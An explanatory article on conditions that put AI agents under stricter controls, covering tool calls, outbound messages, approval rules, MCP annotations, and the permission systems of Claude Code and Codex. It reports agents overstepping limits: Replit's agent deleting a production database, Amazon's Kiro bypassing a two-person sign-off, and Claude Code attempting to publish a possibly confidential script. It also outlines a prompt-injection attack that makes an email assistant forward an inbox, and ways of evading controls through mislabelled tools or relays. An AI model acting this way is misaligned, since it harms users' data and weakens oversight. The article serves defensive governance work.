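# Triggers for stricter controls on AI systems based on tool use and outbound communication

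## What a trigger for stricter controls is

In AI governance, a trigger is a stated condition that, once met, puts an AI system or one of its actions under stricter controls. A company sets a trigger when it requires a manager to approve any message an AI assistant addresses to an outsider. A university policy that puts every program able to delete records into its highest risk class also contains a trigger. Triggers belong to a wider family that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments, which are agreements, frameworks or regulations that specify in advance what someone must do when certain conditions hold.

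The condition can be almost anything someone can check. Some rules depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, and others on the field in which people use it. Many rules about AI agents depend on what a system can do, or has just done, outside itself, such as calling an external tool, running code, reaching the internet or sending a message. To understand these rules, it helps to know which part of the system carries out the actions.

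### Models, systems, agents and tool calls

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model roughly as a computer program, often learned automatically from data, that takes inputs and generates outputs. A language model takes in text and produces text. It has no mailbox or network connection of its own. An AI system, which is what people use, combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks certain content.

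An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by choosing and calling tools. Its developers give it tools, such as a web browser or control of a computer, and write the code that connects them to the model. Bengio and colleagues call the tools and the connecting code "scaffolding". Definitions of an agent vary. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), complains that industry is largely writing the first draft of the definition. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look at how much work a system completes between one point of human involvement and the next, rather than sorting systems into agents and non-agents.

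A tool call is a request by a model that other software carries out. The developer gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the format a request must take. When a task seems to need a tool, the model writes a request in that format, such as the name of a function for sending email followed by a recipient, a subject and a body. A controlling program reads the request, may check it, and runs the function with the passwords and access rights the developer has supplied. The result goes back to the model as input, and the model produces its next request or its final answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that being able to describe an action in text is different from being able to perform it, which depends on software and permissions. This helps anyone writing a trigger, since ordinary software can step in between the request and its execution.

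NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), which reports on a workshop the US standards institute held with about 140 experts, divides tools into those for perception (such as an internet search), reasoning (a calculator) and action (running code, placing a phone call, moving a robotic arm). Rules about tools mostly target two kinds of effect. A state-changing action alters something outside the conversation, such as a file, a record or an account balance. An outbound communication occurs when something the AI system does causes information to leave the environment that the responsible organisation controls. Many tool calls have neither effect, though a single call can have both.

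The basic reason for watching tools and messages is that they let a system affect the world without a person carrying out the step. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) calls this property "directness of impact" and lists it among four characteristics that make a system more of an agent. When a chatbot only answers, a person usually stands between its text and the consequences. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) notes that somebody has to run a chatbot's malicious code before it does harm, whereas an agent can hack a website itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents thereby break an assumption behind existing regulatory frameworks, that the impact of AI necessarily passes through human users. Wang and colleagues, who analysed 695 documented incidents, describe two cases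 that illustrate the difference. A journalist could close the window when Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept declaring its love in 2023, but a company founder learned that Replit's coding agent had deleted the company's production database in 2025 only after the deletion was complete.

### An email assistant in four stages

Suppose a company gradually lets an email assistant do more, possibly using the same model throughout. At first the assistant only reads incoming mail and shows the employee a summary. Some months later it also saves draft replies. Then the company lets it send a reply once the employee has read and approved it. Finally, it sends replies without approval, and the employee sees them only if she checks the sent folder.

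Different triggers catch this assistant at different stages, and small changes of wording move the point a long way.

| Condition in the rule | Stage at which it first holds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system calls any tool | Summarising | Fetching the mail is already a tool call |
| The system reads text written by outsiders | Summarising | Anyone who has the address can write to it |
| The system changes a stored record | Drafting | A saved draft alters the mailbox |
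| The system is able to send mail | Depends on the build | The mail connection may or may not include a sending function |
| A message from the system leaves the company | Sending after a click | The first reply goes to an outside address |
| A message leaves without a person's approval | Sending alone | Nobody clicks |

The ability to send mail can come at any point in the sequence because it depends on choices that the employee never sees. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guidance page from a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, describes an assistant meant only to summarise incoming mail. Its developer chose a ready-made mail extension that can also send mail. A rule about systems "able to send mail" would therefore apply to that assistant from its first day, though nobody has asked it to send anything.

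Conversely, once the button arrives, it looks the same to the employee whether or not the assistant has a sending function. If her click makes her ordinary mail program send the draft, the assistant needs no such function. If the click instead releases a request that the assistant has already made, the assistant does have one, and only the code that waits for the click holds the message back.

OWASP uses the scenario to show the harm an unneeded function can do. An attacker sends the employee an email containing a prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions that an AI system may follow as if its user had given them. The assistant reads the email, searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards what it finds to the attacker. An assistant that could not send messages might still produce a misleading summary after reading the same email, but it could not forward the inbox.

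### The five parts of a trigger

Even a rule that reads like a single instruction, such as "the assistant may not send mail outside the company unless an employee approves it", leaves several things to settle. Whoever implements it must decide what to observe, what test to apply, who makes the decision, what happens then, and how the restriction ends.

In this case, the trigger depends on the recipient field of each request to send. It could instead depend on the list of functions available to the assistant, the text of the message or the log of past calls. For tools in general, participants in NIST's workshop proposed seven bases for sorting them, including what actions a tool enables, whether it can write as well as read, and how well anyone can monitor its effects, but NIST did not settle on one.

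The test here is whether the address ends in the company's own domain, which software can check on thousands of messages a day. Other tests require judgement. OWASP recommends that a human approve "high-impact actions", such as posting social media content, but someone still has to decide whether a two-line reply accepting a meeting is high-impact. *Know Your Risks*, Stanford's guidance on agents, avoids part of this difficulty by listing kinds of action that need approval, including external communications, spending and deletions. Under that list, even a trivial reply about a meeting needs approval if it goes to an outsider.

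In the example, the decision is split between software, which applies the test, and the employee, who gives or withholds approval. OWASP advises that the system receiving the request, here the mail server, should enforce what the assistant may do, rather than leaving this to the model. A rule can require approval from the right people without ensuring that they are asked. In a 2025 case that Wang and colleagues recount, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes. It took an AWS service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours.

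In the example, the message waits when the condition holds. A milder rule might only add a line to a log. A harsher one might take away the sending function or move the whole assistant into a stricter tier. A tier is a category of systems or actions with its own set of required controls. A move to a stricter tier is an escalation, and a move back down is a de-escalation.

A hold on a single message lasts until the employee approves or discards the draft, and the next message starts afresh. It is much harder to state when a tier or a shutdown should end. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, recommend that organisations reassess their restrictions at specified intervals and whenever the risk profile changes, but this doesn't establish what a review would have to find for a restriction to end. Stanford likewise tells system owners to keep reassessing their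 systems and to readjust as scope or risks change, but states no separate condition for moving down a tier. If a rule has no condition for ending a restriction, the restriction may remain after the reason for it has gone, or it may end because people have grown tired of it.

### Before use, at the moment of action, after an incident

A trigger can act at three points in the life of the email assistant, and the people applying it know different things at each.

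A trigger can apply before a system is used, when somebody examines the planned system and assigns it to a class. Stanford requires this for all AI, with an update as capabilities change. One criterion for its High tier is that a system can perform actions that are irreversible or not easily reversible. An assistant that handles sensitive university data arguably meets that criterion as soon as it can send email, because an email is hard to take back. The European Union's AI Act also classifies systems in advance, but Gardhouse and colleagues explain that its high-risk class depends in part on a system's intended use, with listed areas such as education and the administration of justice. An assistant for university admissions could therefore qualify even if it only drafts emails, while one that rearranges dental appointments might never qualify, even if it sends them freely. AI developers'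 capability thresholds can also work in advance. These are levels of measured or suspected model ability at which a developer has promised specific safeguards.

Someone who reviews an action just before it happens can see the actual message and its recipient. The person who classified the assistant in March could not have known that a client would ask for a confidential price list in June, but whoever approves the reply can read both the request and the attachment. Bengio and colleagues use "human in the loop" for arrangements like this, in which people review and approve actions before the system executes them. Such arrangements require someone to be available for each approval.

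The condition can be an incident that has already happened, such as the assistant forwarding a payroll file to a stranger. The company might then switch off sending for every employee, revoke the assistant's login and keep both measures in force while it finds out what happened. For such cases, Stanford's guidance includes kill switches, the ability to revoke sessions and a written response plan.

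Earlier decisions affect which controls are available later. Stanford requires a tested kill switch for the High tier but not for the tiers below, so a classification made months earlier may determine whether anyone has a working switch on the day of the payroll leak. Stanford also suggests that teams set acceptance tests such as "no external emails without approval", which let them try out before launch the check that will later have to work when the system tries to send an email.

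### Access and use

Access means that a system could take an action, and use means that it did. Classification before use can be based on access or intended purpose, while the response to an incident is normally based on use. Approval at the moment of action falls in between, because the system has requested the action but the software has not yet carried it out. For the email assistant, a trigger based on access fires when the developer connects a sending function, while one based on use fires when the assistant sends a message, which may happen months later or never.

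Access is different from ability. A model may be able to write a persuasive letter and address it correctly while the system around it has no way to send it. The usual word for what a system's surroundings allow it to do is affordance, which covers its tools, permissions and network connection. Stix and colleagues use the term more narrowly, excluding permissions. On their account, the infrastructure for sending and receiving email is an affordance, and without it a system cannot use its ability to communicate by email. A permission is an authorisation to use what is available. A system might be able to read posts on a social media site without having permission to publish any, or have permission to publish but no connection to the site.

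OWASP's remedies for its overequipped mail assistant either remove access or control use. The developer can remove access at the tool, by choosing an extension that only reads mail, or at the account, by logging the assistant in to the mail service with read-only rights. The developer can instead control use by keeping the sending function and making the user review every draft and press "send".

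The two kinds of trigger also need different evidence. To establish access, someone has to inspect how the system is set up, or attack it and see what gets through. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls for this kind of evidence when a developer argues that a system is safe because it "cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints", or because it can run only approved tools. An access trigger is met when such a claim stops being true. If someone adds an internet connection, for example, any lighter controls that relied on the system not having one need another justification. Establishing use requires a record of what the system did, and providing that record is one purpose of the audit logs of tool calls that Stanford recommends.

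Access also depends on the whole arrangement and cannot always be judged from a single tool. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the example of read-only access to a database, which prevents direct modification but can still lead to harm if the outputs influence people or pass to systems with broader permissions. The email assistant at its summarising stage has no sending function, but it may pass its summaries to another program that does.

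## What counts as a tool call or an outbound communication

The number of systems a trigger covers depends on what its author means by words such as "tool", "action" and "external", and the documents people borrow these words from use them differently. For example, NIST's grouping of tools classes internet search as perception, not action. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's summary of official guidance, gives searching the web as an example of "action taking". A company that wanted extra safeguards for systems that "take actions" would cover its search assistant if it followed the Singapore summary, but not if it followed NIST. NIST has since started an *AI Agent Standards Initiative* to foster industry-led technical standards, so the vocabulary may become more consistent.

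Anyone who defines a tool call or an outbound communication makes four choices, often without noticing. The definition can describe a mechanism or an effect. It can apply as soon as a system can take an action, or only once it has done so. It can cover only direct actions or also include relayed ones. It must also specify the boundary that information has to cross.

### Mechanism or effect

Tool calls and outbound communications can be defined by mechanism, as technical events such as function calls or network requests, or by effect, as results such as an altered record or a stranger learning something. The European Commission mixes the two in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, where an agent must be able to execute actions that "may interact with or affect their environment", such as issuing function calls. Because of the "or", a system that only looks things up arguably qualifies,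 since a lookup is an interaction even if it changes nothing. The passage describes common usage and has no legal force of its own. But what "tool use" includes still matters, because the Commission adds that a model's tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the provider.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists calling external tools and modifying external state as separate characteristics of agents. Examples of the second are sending emails, writing files and executing transactions. The paper also observes that the vast majority of agents share the same tool-calling design. Software can detect a tool call in a log without any judgement about what the call means. The main weakness of a trigger based on tool calls is that nearly every agent makes them, so it does little more than separate agents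 from plain chatbots. A trigger based on changes to external state can distinguish a refund from a balance enquiry, but someone has to know what each call does to the external system.

Counting a system's tools is a poor substitute for counting its tool calls or outbound communications. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a risk framework for agents, points out that several products can provide the same web search, while a single tool can enable many different actions. It therefore classifies systems by the actions they can carry out, such as running code or modifying documents.

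OpenAI has changed how it defines an "open world" tool in its instructions for developers who connect tools to ChatGPT. Every tool must carry an "open world" label, set to true or false, which influences how ChatGPT presents a call to the user. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Reference* applied the label to a tool that "publishes content or reaches outside the current user's account". Under that text, the developer of a search tool could have argued that the label didn't apply, because a search publishes nothing and touches nobody else's account. A later version shifts the test from an effect, such as publishing, to a mechanism, such as internet access. It applies the label to any tool that goes onto the public internet or deals with an open-ended range of outside parties, and it expressly includes web search even though a search is read-only.

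OpenAI warns that incorrect or missing labels are a common cause of rejection. In the forum thread *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer posting as Hyunje_kim asked how to label a tool that creates a session on the developer's own servers. Someone apparently involved in the reviews replied, without signing, that the label "isn't super well-defined" and suggested checking whether anyone other than the current user can see the effects. A Slack message would count, but a change to the user's own daily digest would not. In another thread on the same forum, *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, someone signing as "Mark G." recommended the label for a tool that connects to anything outside the local sandbox. A web search needs the label under the second reply but not the first. Forum replies are not policy, but a developer whose tool had been rejected had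 to choose an interpretation before resubmitting it.

### Access or use

Most published definitions of an agent are based on what it can access. The European Commission's wording refers to an "ability" to execute actions. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), another governance framework, begins by cataloguing every tool and resource the agent can reach, including those it has never used. One question raised at NIST's workshop, whether a tool "may be configured" with write permissions, goes further. If a calendar connection only reads appointments but an administrator could let it create them by ticking a box, a definition based on that question might already count the connection as one that writes. American courts faced much the same problem with the word "capacity" in telephone law.

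"Communication" more naturally describes something that has happened than something a system is able to do. A firm that says its assistant "does not communicate externally" may mean that the assistant has no sending function, or only that it has not sent anything so far. The word "can" makes it clear that ability is meant, as in the third property of Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), under which an agent "can change state or communicate externally".

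### Direct or relayed action

An action is direct if the system's own request produces the effect, and relayed if something else completes it, such as another agent, an employee, or a program that copies a folder to a partner every night. NIST's list of action tools includes some relays, such as "sub-agents that can interact with outside world". *AGENTSAFE* goes further and requires the description of a multi-agent system to include the resources the agents share and how they communicate with each other.

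If a rule does not count relays, which pass a system's output on to others, an organisation could avoid the rule by placing a relay between the system and every outsider. But if the rule counts every relay, it would cover a manager who reads an AI-written market summary and later repeats its main point to a client, which few people would want. A workable limit might be to count a relay only if it passes the text on substantially unchanged. Reviewers could then compare the two texts, though they will still disagree about how much editing makes a text substantially different.

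### Whose boundary

Information can leave a conversation, a user's account, a company's network or the set of suppliers with whom the company has contracts. These boundaries are rarely the same. OpenAI's *Reference* includes a sample tool that analyses a file the user supplies. The tool is labelled read-only and not open-world, although ChatGPT gives it a link to download the file and it runs on infrastructure that its developer operates. A hospital employee who used such a tool on a patient's file might reasonably think the file had gone to another company.

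The open-world label depends on whether the destination is bounded. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* allows developers to treat a private account or workspace as closed "even when that service is externally hosted". Hyunje_kim had reasoned similarly, describing the writes as staying within "our first-party backend". The servers were first-party only from the developer's point of view, since they did not belong to the user.

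OpenAI's exception makes sense because many companies keep their mail and documents on a supplier's computers. A definition based on where data travels would therefore count a note between two colleagues as an outbound communication. A definition based on contracts avoids this, but it also treats a file as safely inside the company even when nobody has examined the supplier's security. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a scoring scheme for companies, uses a scale instead of a single cutoff. A system scores lowest for reach if it can access one internal system, higher if it can access several, and highest if it can access third-party systems.

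### Six hard cases

The table applies three definitions to cases that often cause disagreement. The first covers any tool call. The narrow definition of outbound communication requires the system itself to send or publish something to people outside the organisation. The broad definition covers any case where something the system did causes information to leave the organisation's control, by any route.

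| Case | Any tool call | Narrow definition | Broad definition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web search whose query leaves the organisation | Yes | No | Yes | Nobody receives a message, but the search company receives the query |
| A page read from a stored copy | Yes | No | No | The system requests the page, and nothing goes out |
| Code run without a network | Yes | No | No | The program may change files but cannot reach anyone |
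| A draft that a person sends | Only if the system saves the draft itself | No | Yes | The person does the sending, but the system wrote what leaves |
| A message to another agent in the same firm | Yes | No | Only if the content travels on | The message itself stays inside |
| A file saved to a shared or public folder | Yes | If the folder is public | If any outsider can open it | Saving a file can publish it without any message |

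How much the search query matters depends on what it contains. A query about the weather in Leeds reveals little, while one that names a company the firm secretly plans to buy reveals a great deal. If an employee emailed that name to the search company, the email would clearly count as outbound communication. NIST's second table doesn't make this distinction. It sorts tools by whether they can write and whether their environment is trusted, and it lists "deep research", in which an agent searches and reads at length, as read-only use of an untrusted environment. A trigger based on the table would account for what an agent can alter and where it operates, but not for what its queries reveal.

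Many systems that store copies of web pages fetch the live page when a copy is missing, which sends an outbound request. A rule that exempts stored pages therefore has to cover missing copies too, either by refusing the request or by treating it as a live search.

Sources disagree about whether cutting the network connection changes how code is categorized or only reduces the danger. NIST lists a "sandboxed code interpreter", which runs programs in a closed-off space, among the ways a model may directly affect its environment. Singapore's guidance, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, treats code execution as a high-risk task and suggests running it in a self-contained environment with limited network and data access. Under that approach, isolation is a control and the task stays high-risk. Under either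 outbound definition, cutting the connection takes the code out of scope. This rewards firms that isolate their systems, but it does not cover a program that deletes the files it was supposed to sort.

The broad definition is hardest to work with when an AI system drafts text for a person to send. It covers both a letter that an employee sends unread and one in which she has replaced every sentence but the greeting. A narrow definition exempts both. Neither definition depends on whether the employee read or changed the draft, which a manager would probably want to know.

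Whether a message from one agent to another counts as an outbound communication depends on what the second agent can do. If it only sorts invoices, the message stays inside the firm. If it handles the firm's correspondence, the first agent's message may become a letter to a customer, even though the first agent has no mail function. The first agent's owner may not know what the second agent can do, particularly if another department runs it.

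A file can become public without any further action by the AI system. Suppose an agent saves a report in an internal folder on Monday, and an employee opens the folder to contractors on Friday. A check on tool calls would miss this, because the report was not outbound when the agent saved it and the agent made no tool call on Friday. A rule to cover this case must also apply to changes in the folder's permissions. Files that an agent keeps for itself raise another question. In *Agents Rule of Two*, a commentary on Meta's rule of the same name, a security practitioner asks whether changing state includes the agent's internal state, and thinks this would be crucial for agents with a persistent scratch pad. The table's "any tool call" column would include a note saved to such a pad if saving it takes a tool call. Neither definition of outbound communication would include the note unless somebody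 outside could read it.

### How a definition is narrowed

People can keep a system out of a stricter tier by reading a definition narrowly, even in good faith. Someone who has built a simple helper for the accounts department may sincerely believe that a policy on "agents" is meant for more advanced systems.

A system's name alone can determine whether it is treated as using tools. Liu and colleagues distinguish "knowledge assistants", which retrieve and synthesise information, from "tool-using agents", and their questionnaire may omit the question about action for a knowledge assistant because such systems "do not act on their environment". But their example of a tool-using agent is one that queries databases, which an assistant that answers staff questions may also do routinely. Mislabelling does limited damage in their scheme because this question does not affect the final tier. If a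 company policy applied only to "agents", however, the name would determine whether the policy covered the system.

A rule based on what a system can do is harder to evade by renaming the system. For example, a policy could apply to any system that can alter a customer record. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic task under EU law is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. Somebody has to update that inventory whenever a supplier adds a function to an existing connection. Grouping tools by the action they enable, as *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* recommends, keeps the list shorter, though a tool that enables several actions must then be listed under each one.

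The term "read-only" causes trouble because it describes what happens to the records being read but doesn't cover the query. OpenAI's own pages are inconsistent on this point. The *Reference* defines a read-only tool as one that does not "send data outside the conversation", yet it gives web search as an example of a read-only action, and a web search has to send its query somewhere. *Build an MCP server* instead defines a tool as read-only if it cannot change state, a test that web search easily passes.

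The remedy is to ask separately whether a tool changes anything and whether it sends anything out. OpenAI's use of two labels comes close to this, since a search tool can be both read-only and open-world. An organisation writing its own trigger can do the same by covering "any request that carries information to a destination outside the organisation". Every search would then meet the condition. This hardly matters if the result is a log entry, but if each search requires approval, a research assistant that makes sixty searches for one report becomes close to useless. Exempting queries that contain no confidential material would help, provided that a person or software can judge where the words of each query came from.

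A rule can also be read narrowly when a task is divided among agents. Suppose one agent reads client files, another writes letters and a third sends them. If the rule applies to each agent separately, the first agent's owner can truthfully say that it sends nothing, and the third agent's owner that it never opens a client file. Two frameworks have wording that prevents this. *AGENTSAFE* includes shared resources and communication between agents in its scope. Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the highest tier of any agent in it, reasoning that a high-risk agent can easily spread its effects to an otherwise low-risk one.

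This wording can be too broad. If a company has connected forty agents and one of them sends mail, a literal reading puts the agent that books meeting rooms in the same tier as the one that writes to customers. Somebody also has to decide where one multi-agent system ends and the next begins. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that systems can be "meaningfully bounded at deployment", an assumption that is harder to make for agents. A possible compromise is to extend the stricter tier only to agents whose output can reach the one that sends mail. That requires a map of the agents' connections, which goes out of date whenever someone adds a new one.

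The last way to narrow a definition is to exclude actions that a human approves. Many definitions do this with a word such as "autonomously" or the phrase "without human approval". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, for instance, defines capabilities as the actions a system can "autonomously execute". Under such a rule, an employee who presses one button to send two hundred letters may take all of them outside the definition, even if she has opened none. Meta warns that a user may end up "blindly confirming" a prompt.

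One response is to count a message as approved only if a person has seen the recipient and the full content and was free to refuse. This is slow for the employee, and she can still scroll to the bottom without reading. A cleaner solution is to leave human approval out of the definition. A message is then outbound whether or not anyone clicks to approve it, and approval becomes one of the controls that follow. The organisation can still decide that a single click is enough for a meeting reminder, but it has to make that decision openly, as a choice of control, instead of classifying the reminder as not outbound. The drawback is that the definition covers more messages, because every letter an employee sends through the system now meets the condition, including those she has read carefully.

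### How a definition is widened

A definition can also be so broad that it covers everything. When a chatbot answers a question, its reply is sent from the provider's servers to the user's screen, so even a cake recipe could count as information leaving the provider's environment. A compliance officer who expects to be blamed for any case the rule misses has some reason to accept this reading, because she won't be blamed for unnecessary reviews.

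The word "output" can be stretched in the same way. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to generate outputs, including content and recommendations, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The definition is meant to be broad because it sets the scope of the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the European lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned it may still not capture the autonomous actions of agents. Nannini and colleagues disagree, arguing that the clause about influence covers an agent's capacity to modify external state. If they are right, the clause works as a statement of scope. It would make a poor trigger for stricter controls, though, because a chatbot's restaurant recommendation can also influence its surroundings.

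A reasonable scale can produce the same result if one high score decides the tier. Under the scheme of Liu and colleagues, a top score on any of twelve dimensions puts a system in the highest tier, so low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious risk. Access to third-party systems earns a top score for reach. Read literally, that includes access to a search engine, so an assistant that only searches public websites is in the same tier as one that can execute payments. If most of a company's systems use outside services, most of them will be in the top tier, and the tier won't help anyone decide which to examine first.

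People have limited time for reviews. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the Singapore government agency IMDA, says that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". A very broad trigger combined with a demanding control can therefore leave the payment system with a more hurried review than it would get under a narrower rule.

Counting an action only when someone other than the user can see the result, as the unsigned forum reply suggested, limits this expansion fairly well. Ordinary answers to the user then fall outside the definition. So does the search that names the takeover target, since no other person sees a message, even though the search company now holds the name. An organisation that cares about such leaks needs an additional condition for confidential information and a way to recognise that information in a query.

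Another option is to replace the general word with a list of the accounts, services and addresses the organisation regards as internal. Everything else is external. This leaves little to interpret, so an employee cannot argue that an unlisted supplier is really part of the firm, and a cautious reviewer cannot treat a listed mailbox as external. However, the list needs constant maintenance, and a new customer may wait for a reply while someone adds an address. It also offers no protection when a listed recipient forwards the message elsewhere.

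A broad definition is easier to justify when the restriction is temporary and arguments over edge cases would waste time, as in OpenAI's pause of September 2026, which covered "tool-use (defined broadly)". In everyday use, an organisation can apply a broad definition for logging and a narrow one for approval. It might log every tool call, including searches and calculations, but hold only messages to outsiders for approval. Borderline cases that aren't held still appear in the log, which makes wrong classifications easier to find later. This works only if someone reads the log, which will be long because it includes every calculation.

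## Approval rules for single actions

A program can check each tool call against a rule before it runs, then allow it, refuse it or send it to a person for review. How well this works depends on what information the request gives the program and how carefully the person reviews the requests they receive.

### One call from request to execution

Anthropic makes Claude Code, a coding agent that reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases adapted from an internal log of the agent's misbehaviour. In one, the agent was debugging and wrote a command that would have posted a script to GitHub Gist, a site for publishing snippets of code. The user might have considered the script confidential.

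Claude Code checks each request in a fixed order, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*. It first applies any rules the user or an administrator has written to allow, refuse or ask about particular commands. If a rule allows every command that begins with the name of GitHub's program, Claude Code normally publishes the script immediately. If no rule matches, the next step depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files but asks the user before most edits, commands and network requests. In auto mode, it also allows edits to files in the user's working folder and sends most other requests to a classifier, a second AI model that judges whether to block the action. The command to publish the script would therefore go to the user in Manual mode and to the classifier in auto mode.

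The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removed the results because they can contain hostile instructions. Without this information, if the agent asks to delete "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

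In the Gist case, the classifier blocks the command and the agent receives the reason, so it can look for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action. The rules therefore specify both when the restriction begins and when it ends, although the user can end it with a single click.

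The outcome also depends on whether someone is available to approve the call. When a script starts Claude Code and nobody has chosen a permission mode or arranged another way to approve calls, any call that needs approval fails. A rule that prompts a programmer at her desk can therefore block the same call in an overnight run.

### What the labels mean

Nobody can write a rule for every tool in advance, so designers also sort actions by label. Most systems allow read-only actions, even though a search query can carry information out. A state-changing action gets more scrutiny, particularly if it is hard to reverse. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit project files without review in auto mode, partly because version control records the changes. An action that reaches outside the system may leak private information and may bring back hostile instructions.

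These labels can also determine which functions an agent receives at all. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), a deputy head of Anthropic's security team, describes how the team thinks about this. An administrator can let an agent draft documents but never send them automatically, or search records but never delete them. If the main fear is that the agent will delete the production database, he advises removing the delete function, because then there are no deletion requests to approve.

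The Model Context Protocol (MCP) turns such labels into fields that software can read. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI applications, called clients, to servers that offer tools. Its March 2025 version introduced these fields, called annotations, which include the open-world and read-only labels that OpenAI requires for ChatGPT tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives their meanings and defaults.

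| Annotation | What it states | Value if missing | What a client may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `title` | A name to display | None | Show the name |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
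| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open range of outside parties | True | Check what comes back for hostile content |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can modify data, destroy it and contact external systems, and that repeating a call may do further harm. In practice, many servers provide no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

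None of the annotations covers reversibility. Sending an email only adds a message to somebody's inbox, so a developer could truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false for an email tool. A client that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would then send the email without asking, although nobody can take it back. The client would also have to use `openWorldHint`.

### Why clients should not trust unknown labels

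The server's author writes the annotations, so a malicious author can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. The protocol ended up calling all annotations hints, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, says more bluntly that clients should never base tool-use decisions on annotations from untrusted servers.

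Each client still has to decide which servers to trust. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it. If so, a user who installs an unfamiliar server just to try it has accepted its author's description of what is safe, probably without realising it.

Falsely labeling a tool as read-only does more damage than falsely labeling it as destructive, because the first removes an approval prompt while the second only adds one. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, always requires approval for a call to a tool with a destructive annotation, even if the tool also has a read-only one. This rule helps with careless or contradictory labels, but it helps less against a dishonest tool author, who can omit the destructive annotation.

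Even an accurate annotation describes a tool, not a particular call. A tool that runs any command has the same annotation whether it is listing the files in a folder or erasing them. A guarantee requires checking the command itself or limiting what it can reach, and the protocol's maintainers recommend network controls and sandboxes for this.

### Approval and network settings in two coding agents

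Codex uses a sandbox to restrict which files and networks a command can reach, and a separate approval policy to determine when it must ask before going further. OpenAI's *权限*, a partly Chinese version of its permissions page, lists three modes: asking the user, automatic review and full access. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but its permission modes work with or without it.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
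|---|---|---|
| Usual starting point | Auto mode in interactive sessions, from version 2.1.283 | Asks the user before leaving the sandbox |
| Runs without review | Reading and, in auto mode, editing in the working folder | Reading, editing and running commands inside the sandbox |
| Reviewer for other actions | The classifier, or the user in Manual mode | The user, or a reviewer agent if the user turns on automatic review |
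| Network | The classifier normally allows read-only web requests and blocks sensitive data going to outside addresses | Off for commands unless the user approves or enables it |
| If the automatic reviewer fails | The action does not run | The action does not run |
| Fewest controls | A bypass mode, with a few remaining prompts | Full access, with no sandbox or approvals |

Codex's stricter "untrusted" policy required approval for every command that changed anything, even if the sandbox contained it. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired the policy in August 2026. For ordinary commands, the trigger in Codex is now mostly whether the command would leave the sandbox. In Claude Code's auto mode, the trigger is a judgement about what the command would do and whether the user authorised it.

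The two approaches can treat the same command differently. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a folder of old notes from the project. Codex can run the deletion without review because the folder is inside the sandbox, while Claude Code sends it to a classifier whose default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Codex stops for approval before a harmless request to an ordinary web page, but Claude Code does not.

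Both agents allow finer control over destinations. Codex users can list the domains that commands may contact, and a deny rule overrides an allow rule. By default, its web search uses a stored index instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that, for its own staff, the company allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command has to specify the hosts it needs, and approval opens them for that command alone. Clinton calls a list of permitted destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent then has nowhere to send stolen data. The list has to be narrow, because the script from the debugging case can still get out if the list includes a site where anyone can publish, such as GitHub.

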